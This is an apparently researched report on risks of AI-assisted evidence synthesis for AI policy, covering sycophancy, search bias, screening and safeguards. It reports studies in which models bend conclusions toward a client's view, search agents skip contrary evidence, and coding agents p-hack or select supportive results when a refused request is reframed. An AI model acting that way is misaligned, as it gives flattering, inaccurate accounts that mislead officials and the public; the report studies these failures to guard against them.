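# Risks of AI-assisted evidence synthesis in scientific advice on AI policy

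## How evidence reaches AI policy and where language models enter

Evidence synthesis is the methodical summary of existing research on a question. It ranges from a quick literature review to a systematic review, in which a team follows a written plan to find, select, appraise and combine all the relevant studies. Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence depend on such summaries because ministers and officials cannot read thousands of papers. They usually read the research in a policy brief, a short document that condenses the evidence for decision-makers. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text to answer questions and write, now help produce these documents, from the search for studies to the final wording.

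A distorted review can lead to a misinformed law even if every sentence is true and everyone involved acted in good faith. A search might miss the studies from one region, a summary might drop a caveat, and a brief might put the benefits on its first page and the drawbacks in an annex, leaving legislators with a false picture. These distortions are harder for a fact-checker to catch than references to works that do not exist, which led South Africa to withdraw a draft national AI policy.

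### The steps of a review

*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (Scotti, Young and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual sequence of steps. A small question from AI policy, whether a legal duty to report AI incidents reduces harm, illustrates what each step involves. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused damage or nearly did. The question is practical. The Preliminary Report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep incident databases.

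The team begins by making the question precise. Medical reviewers often use a framework called PICO, for population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Here the population might be companies that deploy general-purpose AI systems, and the intervention might be a duty to report incidents within a fixed time. The comparison might be voluntary reporting or no reporting, and the outcome might be injuries or financial losses. The choice of outcome greatly affects what the review can show. If the outcome is deaths, there is probably almost nothing to review. If it is the number of recorded incidents, the review won't measure harm, because a duty to report raises that number whether or not anyone is safer.

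The team next writes a protocol, or plan for the review, and ideally publishes it before the search begins. The protocol defines which studies count as relevant. For incident reporting, the hardest decision is whether to include studies from other industries, since aviation and medicine have decades of experience with reporting and AI has very little. If the team decides this after seeing the results, it can unknowingly include the industries where reporting worked and find reasons to exclude the others.

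Reviewers then search bibliographic databases, study registers and unpublished or semi-published material such as government reports. The search returns many irrelevant records. A query for "incident reporting", for example, will return many papers about hospitals. Screening means deciding which records belong in the review. At least two people screen independently, first on titles and abstracts and then on full texts, and they also follow up citations to find studies that the search missed. The key measure is recall, the share of relevant studies that a search or screening step keeps. If only ten relevant studies exist, losing two could change the review's answer.

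The next step is data extraction, in which two reviewers copy each study's results and main features into a common table, including the country, the type of reporting duty, the years covered and the change in harm. They also judge the risk of bias, meaning how far a study's design could have distorted its result. For example, a before-and-after comparison in one country cannot separate the effect of a reporting law from the effect of safer products released in the same year. Some kinds of synthesis skip this judgement. Scotti and colleagues give the example of scoping reviews, which map a field and do not usually estimate an effect.

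Finally, the team combines the studies. If they are similar enough, it can pool their numbers in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. Otherwise it writes a structured account in prose, which is more likely here. Suppose the team concludes that several studies from aviation and hospitals suggest that reporting helps when someone analyses the reports, and that there is almost no direct evidence on AI. Someone must then summarise this on one page for a minister. They could write "reporting works in other industries" or "there is little evidence that reporting works for AI". Both are faithful to the synthesis, but the first would encourage the minister to support reporting for AI and the second would discourage it.

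### Expert reports and the bodies that write them

Much of the advice that governments receive on AI comes from narrative reports rather than systematic reviews. In a narrative report, a group of experts decides which research matters, writes an account of it and revises the draft after comments. This approach is reasonable for AI, where a good part of the evidence consists of company documents, laboratory tests and theoretical arguments that are hard to fit into an extraction table. Experts can also point out that a widely cited result is weak, which a mechanical count of studies would not show. But readers cannot reconstruct which studies the experts considered and left out, so they cannot tell whether another group would have chosen differently.

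The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park started the series, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition covers only what the writers call emerging risks, those at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It leaves out privacy, copyright, bias and environmental effects, which the first edition covered. The writers state this limit plainly, but briefs for ministers that cite the report as the scientific view of AI risk tend to omit such details.

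The UN Panel is newer and has a wider remit. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They first met in March and published the Preliminary Report in July, after about three months of work. Their mandate is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, without prescribing policy. According to the United Nations (2026), governments were to hear the findings at a meeting in Geneva that month, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Bengio also co-chairs the Panel, which cites the Safety Report repeatedly, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate searches of the literature would be.

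Most advice probably reaches policymakers through less visible channels. Government analysts write briefs, departments commission outside reviews, and think tanks and consultancies publish their own studies. Some organisations contribute in several of these ways. Bengio and colleagues list the think tanks RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the consultancy Deloitte among their reviewers, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products are the subject of their report.

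### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Panel emphasizes the risk of waiting, because by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it.

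Ordinary systematic reviews are too slow for this situation. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2026) says that a review usually takes a year or more, much of it spent on screening, and *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* says that reviews commonly take more than two years from the published protocol. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double three to six times during a two-year review, and the review's findings could describe systems that few people still use.

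AI's reading speed appeals to commissioners, the ministries or agencies that order reviews and usually pay for them. The Panel mentions that AI-assisted screening may have cut workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* describes a 2025 study in which an AI agent system called Otto-SR took two days to reproduce and update an issue of reviews from Cochrane, the main publisher of systematic reviews in health. By the usual estimate, that work would take one person twelve years.

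Faster reviews help with only part of the dilemma, though. They shorten the time between a study's publication and its reaching a minister, but not the time between an AI system's release and the first good study of its effects. For many policy questions, the delay comes from waiting for that first study. The Panel has inventoried the instruments that companies and governments use to govern AI, and finds the evidence of their real-world effectiveness thin. A language model could search this literature in an afternoon, but the evidence would still be thin, and the danger is that the model would write a fluent summary that obscures this.

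### Where language models are in use

Figures on adoption differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Scotti and colleagues examined 2,271 reviews published between 2017 and 2024 in three venues with high standards: Cochrane's database, the social-science journal *Campbell Systematic Reviews* and *Environmental Evidence*. Only about 5% explicitly reported using machine learning, mostly for screening, and much of that period predates the general use of language models. The 5% is a minimum, because about 12% of the reviews used software with machine-learning functions, and roughly nine in ten of those did not make clear whether the reviewers had switched the functions on.

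*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (2025), a study with access to a producer's own projects, reports a much higher figure. Of the 39 commissioned reviews on health and welfare it followed, 27 (69%) used some form of AI or machine learning. The sample is small and comes from one producer, but someone ordered these reviews for a purpose, which makes them closer to policy work than most journal articles are.

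AI use among researchers in general has risen fast. A 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier covered more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries (UIDP, 2025). Of these, 58% used AI tools at work, up from 37% a year earlier. Elsevier's summary, *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, adds that 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies and 51% use it for literature reviews. These shares presumably refer to AI users rather than all respondents, since 61% is more than the 58% who used AI at all. Elsevier sells such tools, so it has an interest in the trend.

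Reviewers disclose more modest uses of AI in their published work. Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, sampled 188 systematic reviews that carry a statement on AI use. In 92% of them, the authors said they had used AI only for writing, for instance to polish the language. Two of the 188 gave their prompts, and 58% reported no registered protocol. The sample contains only reviews with a statement, so it cannot show how common AI use is, and authors who used a model for more sensitive tasks than proofreading may have been less likely to disclose it. A review of health research, *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (2026), found 111 published reviews that report using AI tools, most often to screen titles and abstracts and always with some human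 oversight.

Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, note that many tools have developed further since earlier reviews and that generative AI is automating more and more of the work. The guidelines in *ARISMA* (2026) observe that AI is entering review work before norms for validation and disclosure have settled. They also make the acceptable role of AI depend on the purpose of the review, so a use that is harmless in mapping a field may be unacceptable in estimating an effect. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane chose two tools from 48 submissions for testing, without endorsing either.

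Evidence on how governments use AI for evidence synthesis comes more from individual cases than from usage rates, and many of the documented cases are British. NIHR HAPRU's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025), from a health policy research unit, notes that some government and health bodies already use Elicit, an AI research assistant, although nobody yet knows how reliable it is. Avis (2026) describes a pilot of AI tools in rapid evidence reviews for international development, and notes that the norms of evidence in that field differ from those in health research, where most of the testing has been done. The same caution about relying on tests from health research applies to AI policy. The Innovation Research Caucus' *Using AI in Evaluation* (2025), written for the national funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used an AI tool to find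 literature on whether and how evaluators should use AI.

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed government case, a trial run with two UK departments in early 2024. Two junior researchers reviewed the same question, how the spread of technology affects British growth and productivity, one with AI tools and one without. The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours, 23% less than the 117.75 hours for the human-only review. Most of the time was saved in analysing and synthesising the papers. However, the AI-assisted first draft was weaker and took 27 hours to revise, compared with about 18 for the other. The finished reviews were of similar quality but shared only four references, out of 20 in one and 22 in the other. Because only one person did each review, it is impossible to tell how much of that difference came from the tools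 and how much from the researchers, and the models of early 2024 are long out of date. Still, a department that had ordered only one of these reviews would not have known that another credible review of the same question could rest on largely different evidence.

Funders are now paying for AI systems built for evidence synthesis. DESTINY covers climate and health, and EPPI Centre's *DESTINY* page describes it as AI-powered living evidence, meaning a synthesis that researchers keep updating as new studies appear. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) gives its funding as £10.2 million from the Wellcome Trust over four years. Newcastle University announced METIUS (Mobilising Evidence Through AI and User-informed Synthesis), which Queen's University Belfast leads, in *AI investment to guide global policy with scientific evidence* (2025). According to UKRI's *AI investment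 to transform global policy with scientific evidence*, METIUS has £11.5 million for five years from October 2025 and will begin with subjects such as education, crime and justice, climate and international development. AI policy is not on that list, so for now a ministry with a question about AI is more likely to use a general-purpose model or a commercial research assistant.

Three distortions matter most when a language model helps synthesize evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. An official who asks for evidence that incident reporting works, for example, may receive a stronger case than the literature supports. Citation errors are either fabricated citations, which refer to works that do not exist, or unsupported citations, which refer to real works that do not say what the text claims. Framing bias is distortion through emphasis, scope,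 order or wording, and it can occur even when every statement in a text is defensible. For example, a brief on incident reporting might devote four paragraphs to the costs to companies and one line to injuries.

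## The commissioner's question and the model's tendency to agree

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether companies should need a licence before they release a powerful AI model, and the minister has already said publicly that they should. An official asks a language model to review the evidence, or hires a contractor who uses one. Even if nobody asks for a biased answer, the minister's view can enter the review through the question, what the model has been told about the person asking, or requests for revision.

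Leading questions are the easiest to recognise. "What evidence shows that licensing reduces harm?" assumes the answer, while a commissioner who writes "we think licensing works, can you check?" at least presents it as a belief. A trained reviewer would rewrite both to ask how much harm occurs where regulators require licences, compared with where they don't, but a model will usually answer the question as worded.

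Context is harder to see because many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, read files in a shared folder or run under standing instructions that name the organisation. The official might type a neutral question while the minister's speech is in the assistant's memory. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) recreates this situation for AI agents that do financial analysis. The researchers write a note about the user's preferences for a company and present it to the agent as if its memory tool had returned it. Anyone who later read only the user's question would find nothing wrong.

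Revision can also tilt the review. The first draft describes the evidence on licensing as mixed. The official asks whether it could be more decisive, then whether the aviation studies deserve more weight, then whether the conclusion understates them. Each request is reasonable, and the official stops when the draft looks right. Even if the model had no tendency to agree and each redraft differed a little by chance, keeping the first one she liked would still tilt the review towards her view.

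### Why models agree

Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. If people prefer answers that share their views, the training will reward agreement along with helpfulness.

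*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, examined whether people prefer such answers. The researchers took data Anthropic had collected on which of two answers people preferred, and described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how well each feature predicted people's choices. People tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

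Later work has narrowed this explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of the same kind, using a grader that also considered whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Counting agreeable answers without considering whether the user was right will therefore overstate the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence from 17 models that this later training does amplify sycophancy, while larger scale and training for reasoning strengthen resistance to it. It also notes conflicting results on whether models are sycophantic before they receive any human feedback.

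Another explanation for sycophancy, besides a tendency to please the user, is that models give too much weight to whatever is in their context. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models frequently move towards a claim in the prompt whether or not it is presented as the user's own belief. The shift grows with the stated reliability of the claim's source, and when a supposedly reliable source contradicts the user, models more often agree with the source. The two explanations can both be partly right, but they suggest different precautions. If sycophancy comes mainly from a tendency to please the user, hiding the minister's opinion should solve most of the problem. If it comes mainly from overweighting the context, a ministry position paper in the project folder could bias the review even when the commissioner's identity is hidden.

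### How far current models give way

Researchers measure different behaviours as sycophancy, so no single number describes how sycophantic a model is. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three established tests. One counts how often the model changes a factual answer after the user objects, another counts how often it mirrors the user's opinions, and the third looks for answers that protect the user's self-image. The test of factual answers is the most relevant to evidence reviews, though conclusions about policy also involve judgement.

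Early measurements found high rates of sycophancy. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked models medical and mathematical questions and then disagreed with the answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives their overall rate of sycophantic behaviour as 58.2%, but the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Once sycophancy had begun, it persisted 78.5% of the time. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

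Anthropic more recently measured sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was measuring its own product, and personal advice differs greatly from a literature review. Still, the variation between topics is a reason not to assume that a low average holds for a contested policy question.

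Models are more likely to agree with a wrong opinion under sustained pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) began with multiple-choice questions that three models answered correctly even when the researchers swapped the options, which showed that the models knew the answers. The researchers then counted how many of these answers changed in response to at least one wrong opinion. All three models gave way more often over several rounds than in a single one. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving in under pressure lowered models' accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, drifted as much as the others under pressure. This is less encouraging than the results from the 17 models, and it applies directly to the official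 who keeps asking for another draft.

### Search tools that start from a wrong belief

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of sycophancy in policy reviews. In the closest experiments, researchers give a question and a hint about the answer to a search agent, a model that can run its own searches and open documents.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. In one experiment, the agent had to find out, for example, who wrote a certain set of tables. Equal numbers of documents supported the right person and a wrong one. The user either asked only the question or also named the wrong person and added, "but I'm not sure — can you check?" The agent had eight tool calls to search and read before answering.

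The table gives the effect of that one added sentence on up to 200 worlds per model. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Fewer runs that found contrary evidence | Fewer runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
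| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | no loss detected | no drop | no drop |

The agents failed at different stages. The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary documents, and Luna tended to put the suggested name into its searches. Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary documents but opened them less often. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax generally opened them and still gave more wrong answers. When MiniMax had opened a document with the right answer, it still gave a wrong answer containing the user's candidate 45% of the time.

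Part of the GPT result may come from the search tool, which matched keywords. An agent that searches for the suggested name will get documents about that person, whether or not it tends to agree. A commissioner would be misled either way. The test worlds are also very simple, with documents of about 18 words and one correct answer. A real review has hundreds of long papers and a conclusion that reasonable people could dispute, so the sizes of these losses don't apply to real reviews. But the three Claude models with no detected loss show that this failure is avoidable, and that the choice of model can matter more than the wording of the question.

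Tests on the open web are older. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited "deep research" tools, which search the web at length and write a report with citations. On debate questions, 55% to 95% of their answers were one-sided, depending on the tool. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers both to a question worded in favour of a position and to one worded against it. An official who received only one of these reports would have had little sign that the tool could also produce the other. The models behind these tools have since been replaced, so the percentages don't describe current tools, but it is easy to repeat the test by asking a current tool the same question from both sides.

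### Agents under pressure for a result

Many reviews now include some data analysis, the area where researchers have studied pressure most closely. They worry about p-hacking, which is trying many versions of an analysis and reporting one that gives a statistically significant result, usually a p-value below 0.05.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues asked in the title of a February 2026 paper whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, p-hack. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave the agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and put them under increasing pressure to find one. When the researchers asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. When they presented the same search as a way to report uncertainty,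 the agents tried one specification after another and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the study's design left more choices open. In a policy review, the equivalent might be "give us the most optimistic reading that the evidence allows", which sounds like a request for a range.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, examined the agents' estimates separately from their conclusions. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. One version of the prompt told the agent it was a researcher who believed in the effect and favoured tougher immigration laws. This changed some of the agents' methods but hardly moved their estimates. The number of runs that found support for the hypothesis rose from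 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, both well within chance.

Another version told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The number of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18, although the estimates stayed almost the same. For Codex, it rose from 3 to 5. The plans and reports show how Claude Code's verdicts changed. Under the ordinary prompt, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted a decision rule that the agent had written in advance, such as declaring support only if four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the instruction to select, only 2 did. Twelve plans had no criterion for a verdict, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Checking only the numbers would not have revealed this. Similarly, a literature review could state the conclusion the client hoped for even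 if every row of its extraction table were correct.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found the same distinction between holding a belief and asking for a result in a much larger experiment, which ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models, three datasets and five kinds of instruction. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The share of supportive conclusions differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instruction and one that openly encouraged p-hacking. The gap was largest for an AI policy question, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. A second model audited every run and rejected 57% of those under the p-hacking instruction, against 23% under the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

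Pressure towards scepticism can do as much damage. Balani and Panda gave a model summaries of four kinds of result and asked for a report under four instructions, 30 times for each combination. When they asked it to be "as brutally critical as possible" about a real and consistent effect, 97% of the reports wrongly cast doubt on it. None did under a neutral instruction. A ministry that opposes licensing could therefore get a misleading review by asking for a tough one. But when a confounding factor explained the apparent effect, the model described it correctly in all 120 reports, whatever the instruction. When the study was too small to settle anything, every report written under pressure to find something positive was wrong. Unexpectedly, most of these reports didn't claim an effect but called the study a clean null. A language model judged all the reports, so the exact percentages depend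 partly on its standards.

Refusals also vary from one attempt to the next. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか*, tested how firmly models refuse questionable research requests. Claude consistently refused to remove outliers after the fact to reach significance, while ChatGPT did it 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. All three complied at least 75% of the time with a less clearly improper request, to stop data collection at a convenient moment. At these rates, a client who keeps asking will usually get the analysis, and the record of the final attempt will look like an ordinary request. Searching for a significant result also leaves a statistical trace. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), coding agents reran an economic analysis, and their reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had searched over specifications, including different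 measures of employment.

### How far human researchers bend

Human reviewers have clients too, and the effects of this are best measured in medicine. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* gives the findings of an earlier edition of the Cochrane review on industry sponsorship, based on 48 studies. Industry-sponsored research on drugs and devices was more likely to report that the product worked, less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the 2017 edition by Lundh and colleagues, which pooled 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and largely confirmed earlier findings.

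The effect of industry funding can be large. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the maker had paid for the study than when industry had not funded it. Among the intervention studies, none of the 16 funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a difference in the same direction, with 92% of the trials funded only by industry favouring the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

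Not all of this is bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work. A mismatch between a study's results and its conclusions is a better sign of bias, because the choice of product can't explain it. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, an analysis of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks, cites earlier research in which results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others. Claude Code did something similar when asked to select supportive results.

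These figures should not be applied directly to commissioned policy research. A ministry has a political position and often a deadline, but it seldom has a product to sell, and it may need to know that a policy will fail. The immigration data offer a more relevant comparison, though those teams had no client. Alizadeh and colleagues compared teams whose members held anti-immigration views with neutral ones. The average estimate was −0.013 standard deviations for the anti-immigration teams and −0.001 for the neutral teams, a small difference in the expected direction, and 2 of 24 teams in each group declared the hypothesis supported. In that study, human beliefs slightly shifted the estimates but not the verdicts, whereas the instruction to select changed Claude Code's verdicts without changing its estimates. A safeguard designed for human bias might therefore miss this change in verdicts.

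### A paired-brief test

A commissioner can measure the problem directly with a paired-brief test. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a team gives a model a set of studies on licensing 20 times, with a note that the client is a ministry that favours licensing. The team then repeats the task 20 times with a note that the ministry opposes licensing. Everything else stays the same, and each run starts without any memory of the others. Two people who can't see the notes read the 40 conclusions and record whether each one says that the evidence supports licensing. They find that 15 of the first 20 conclusions say so, compared with 7 of the second 20.

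The shares are 75% and 35%, a gap of 40 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is √(0.75 × 0.25/20 + 0.35 × 0.65/20), or about 0.144. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 28 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 68 points. A method better suited to small samples gives roughly 9 to 62. Under both methods, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true effect could be modest or very large. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 160 runs per client, which is practical with a model but not with human reviewers.

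The odds ratio between 15 to 5 and 7 to 13 is about 5.6. That falls within the range from research on drinks, although those studies compared sponsored research with unsponsored research and this test compares two opposed sponsors. The invented gap is also larger than the 15-point gap Alizadeh and colleagues found (2 and 5 runs out of 20) when they only gave the agent a belief. A test of this size can't distinguish a 15-point gap from zero, so a team that runs it 20 times and finds no difference has ruled out only a large effect.

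The team can't tell from the gap which answer is right or which client caused the shift. To find out which client caused it, the team needs another 20 runs with no client named. If 8 of those runs support licensing, the model mainly shifted its answers towards the ministry in favour, and if 14 do, it mainly shifted them towards the opponent. The neutral answer could still be wrong, because the model may favour one side even when no client is named, or the studies may be poor.

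The interval covers only chance variation between runs. Another model, another note or another set of studies could produce a different gap. Because the team supplied the studies, the test also leaves out search problems, which caused most of the damage for the two GPT models. In a more demanding test, the model would find its own studies, and the team would compare the two sets of studies as well as the two conclusions.

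### Safeguards and their limits

The easiest precaution is to rewrite the question before giving it to the model. Experiments reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that statements produce more sycophancy than questions, and that sycophancy increases with the certainty the user expresses. Turning a statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions to the model did. Instructions can also make a model less accurate. Xiao and Yu told each agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, but MiniMax opened more contrary documents and became 10.5 points less accurate. A team that relies on such an instruction should test it on the model it uses.

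A neutral question doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that Google's AI answers favoured one side on some contested questions, including whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis. A neutrally worded question can also be too narrow. "What are the costs of licensing for developers?" contains no opinion, but a review that answers it will give a minister only the case against licensing.

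A protocol in a dated public register goes further because it sets out what will count as support before the search begins. For licensing, the protocol might allow a finding of support only if at least three studies with a low risk of bias find less harm and no study of similar quality finds more. Claude Code's verdicts flipped mainly in runs without a rule like this. But the rule works only if someone compares it with the finished conclusion, and Bastounis and colleagues found that many reviews report no registered protocol.

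Language models also make it easier to get around registration. A team using a model can try several draft protocols over a weekend and register the one that gives the preferred answer, which would be difficult if people had to carry out each review themselves. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that existing safeguards don't transfer easily to language models and proposes preregistering for the next model. Nobody can tune a plan to a model that doesn't exist yet. A ministry with a deadline can't wait for a new release, but it could require the final run to use a model that the team didn't use while drafting the protocol.

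The team deals with context by hiding the client's identity. It turns off the assistant's memory, starts from a fresh account and leaves the ministry's name out of the instructions. It should take even more care to leave out the ministry's opinion, since the same review of earlier work describes a study in which a simple statement of opinion reliably produced sycophancy while claimed expertise hardly mattered. In practice, the team can't hide everything. A question about one country's draft licensing law identifies the client well enough, and the model needs some facts about the client to be useful, such as the ministry's legal powers. The team can supply these facts without saying how the minister hopes to use those powers. If the ministry's papers belong in the corpus, the team should include them as evidence to appraise, alongside those of its opponents.

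Logs make it possible to check the other precautions. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should disclose the exact prompts they used, just as they disclose code and data. For a review, the log also has to include discarded runs, so that readers can see how the reported results were selected. It has to cover the search too, because the order of search results can affect which evidence an agent reads. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave agents 200 questions from a benchmark built on medical systematic reviews and scored each study from −1 to 1 according to the direction of its evidence. The average score of the studies that the agents opened differed by 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies were at the top of the results. A report could therefore summarise and cite the opened studies accurately and still favour one side. The researchers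 could partly correct for this bias, but only because they had recorded which documents the agent could have chosen and how likely it was to choose each one. Commercial tools don't necessarily give users that information.

A log alone isn't enough to judge whether a conclusion is sound. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines a logged search with a test on data the agent didn't use in the search, which helps separate real improvements from lucky ones. A review team could imitate this by holding back some studies and checking whether its conclusion still holds when it adds them. There may well be only ten relevant studies on licensing, which would be too few to hold any back.

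The remaining safeguard is a contract that bars the client from editing the conclusions. Sponsors of drug trials have often been involved long before the conclusions are written. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor. A policy client has legitimate reasons to comment, for instance when a review misdescribes current law. The contract can let the ministry send factual corrections in writing and require the team to publish them with its replies. It should also forbid the team from pasting those comments into the model with a request to address them, because that would restart the cycle of revision with the client's wishes stated in the prompt. No contract can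 stop a contractor who wants the next commission from guessing what the ministry would like, and softer wording can tilt a summary even when the formal conclusion does not change. Conflict-of-interest rules address this incentive more directly than any software setting.

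## Searching for studies and screening them

Even with a neutral question and a registered protocol, a review of licensing can go wrong before anyone reads a study. The team has to choose where to search, who writes the search terms, and who screens the resulting records. Language models can now do all of this work. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later because the finished report doesn't show which relevant studies the team missed.

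Researchers judge searching and screening by recall, specificity and precision. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that are found and kept. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that a screener correctly excludes, and precision is the share of kept records that are relevant. A screener who keeps everything has perfect recall and zero specificity, so recall means little on its own. Reviewers still care most about recall, because a person can remove an irrelevant record later but will never see a relevant one that was already excluded. Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many relevant studies exist, so most of the tests below use the list of studies in a finished human review as the answer key.

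### Why evidence on AI policy is hard to search

AI policy has no equivalent of the few large databases that index most medical trials under standard subject headings. A useful study of licensing could be a preprint (a paper that its authors post before peer review), a company's report on its own model, a consultancy's survey or a long forum post. The vocabulary also keeps changing, so a search for one term will miss papers that use only another. Writers have called much the same systems "foundation models", "frontier models" and, in EU law, "general-purpose AI models", and a licensing scheme may go under "authorisation", "approval" or "registration".

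Recent reviews of technical AI research show that even large searches can miss relevant papers. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) ran a Boolean search, which joins keywords with AND and OR, in the preprint server arXiv and the computer-science index DBLP. The search returned 126,244 records but missed about one in seven of the relevant papers already known. Many of the missed papers were foundational ones whose abstracts never mention language models, or papers that avoid the field's standard terms. Reviewers usually look for such papers by following citations, but this can miss them too if the results are filtered with the same search terms. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) collected 52,912 papers linked by citation to those it already had, then kept only those that matched its original search terms. Ten matched, and one was included in the review. The paper acknowledges that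 this procedure may have missed relevant work that uses different vocabulary.

A search in English will also miss most of what Chinese officials and researchers write about China's own rules. Even when a search finds studies in Chinese, reviewers may wrongly exclude them. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which English-speaking reviewers wrongly excluded 6 of 53 non-English studies. A model that reads Chinese could plausibly do better, but only if someone searches Chinese sources.

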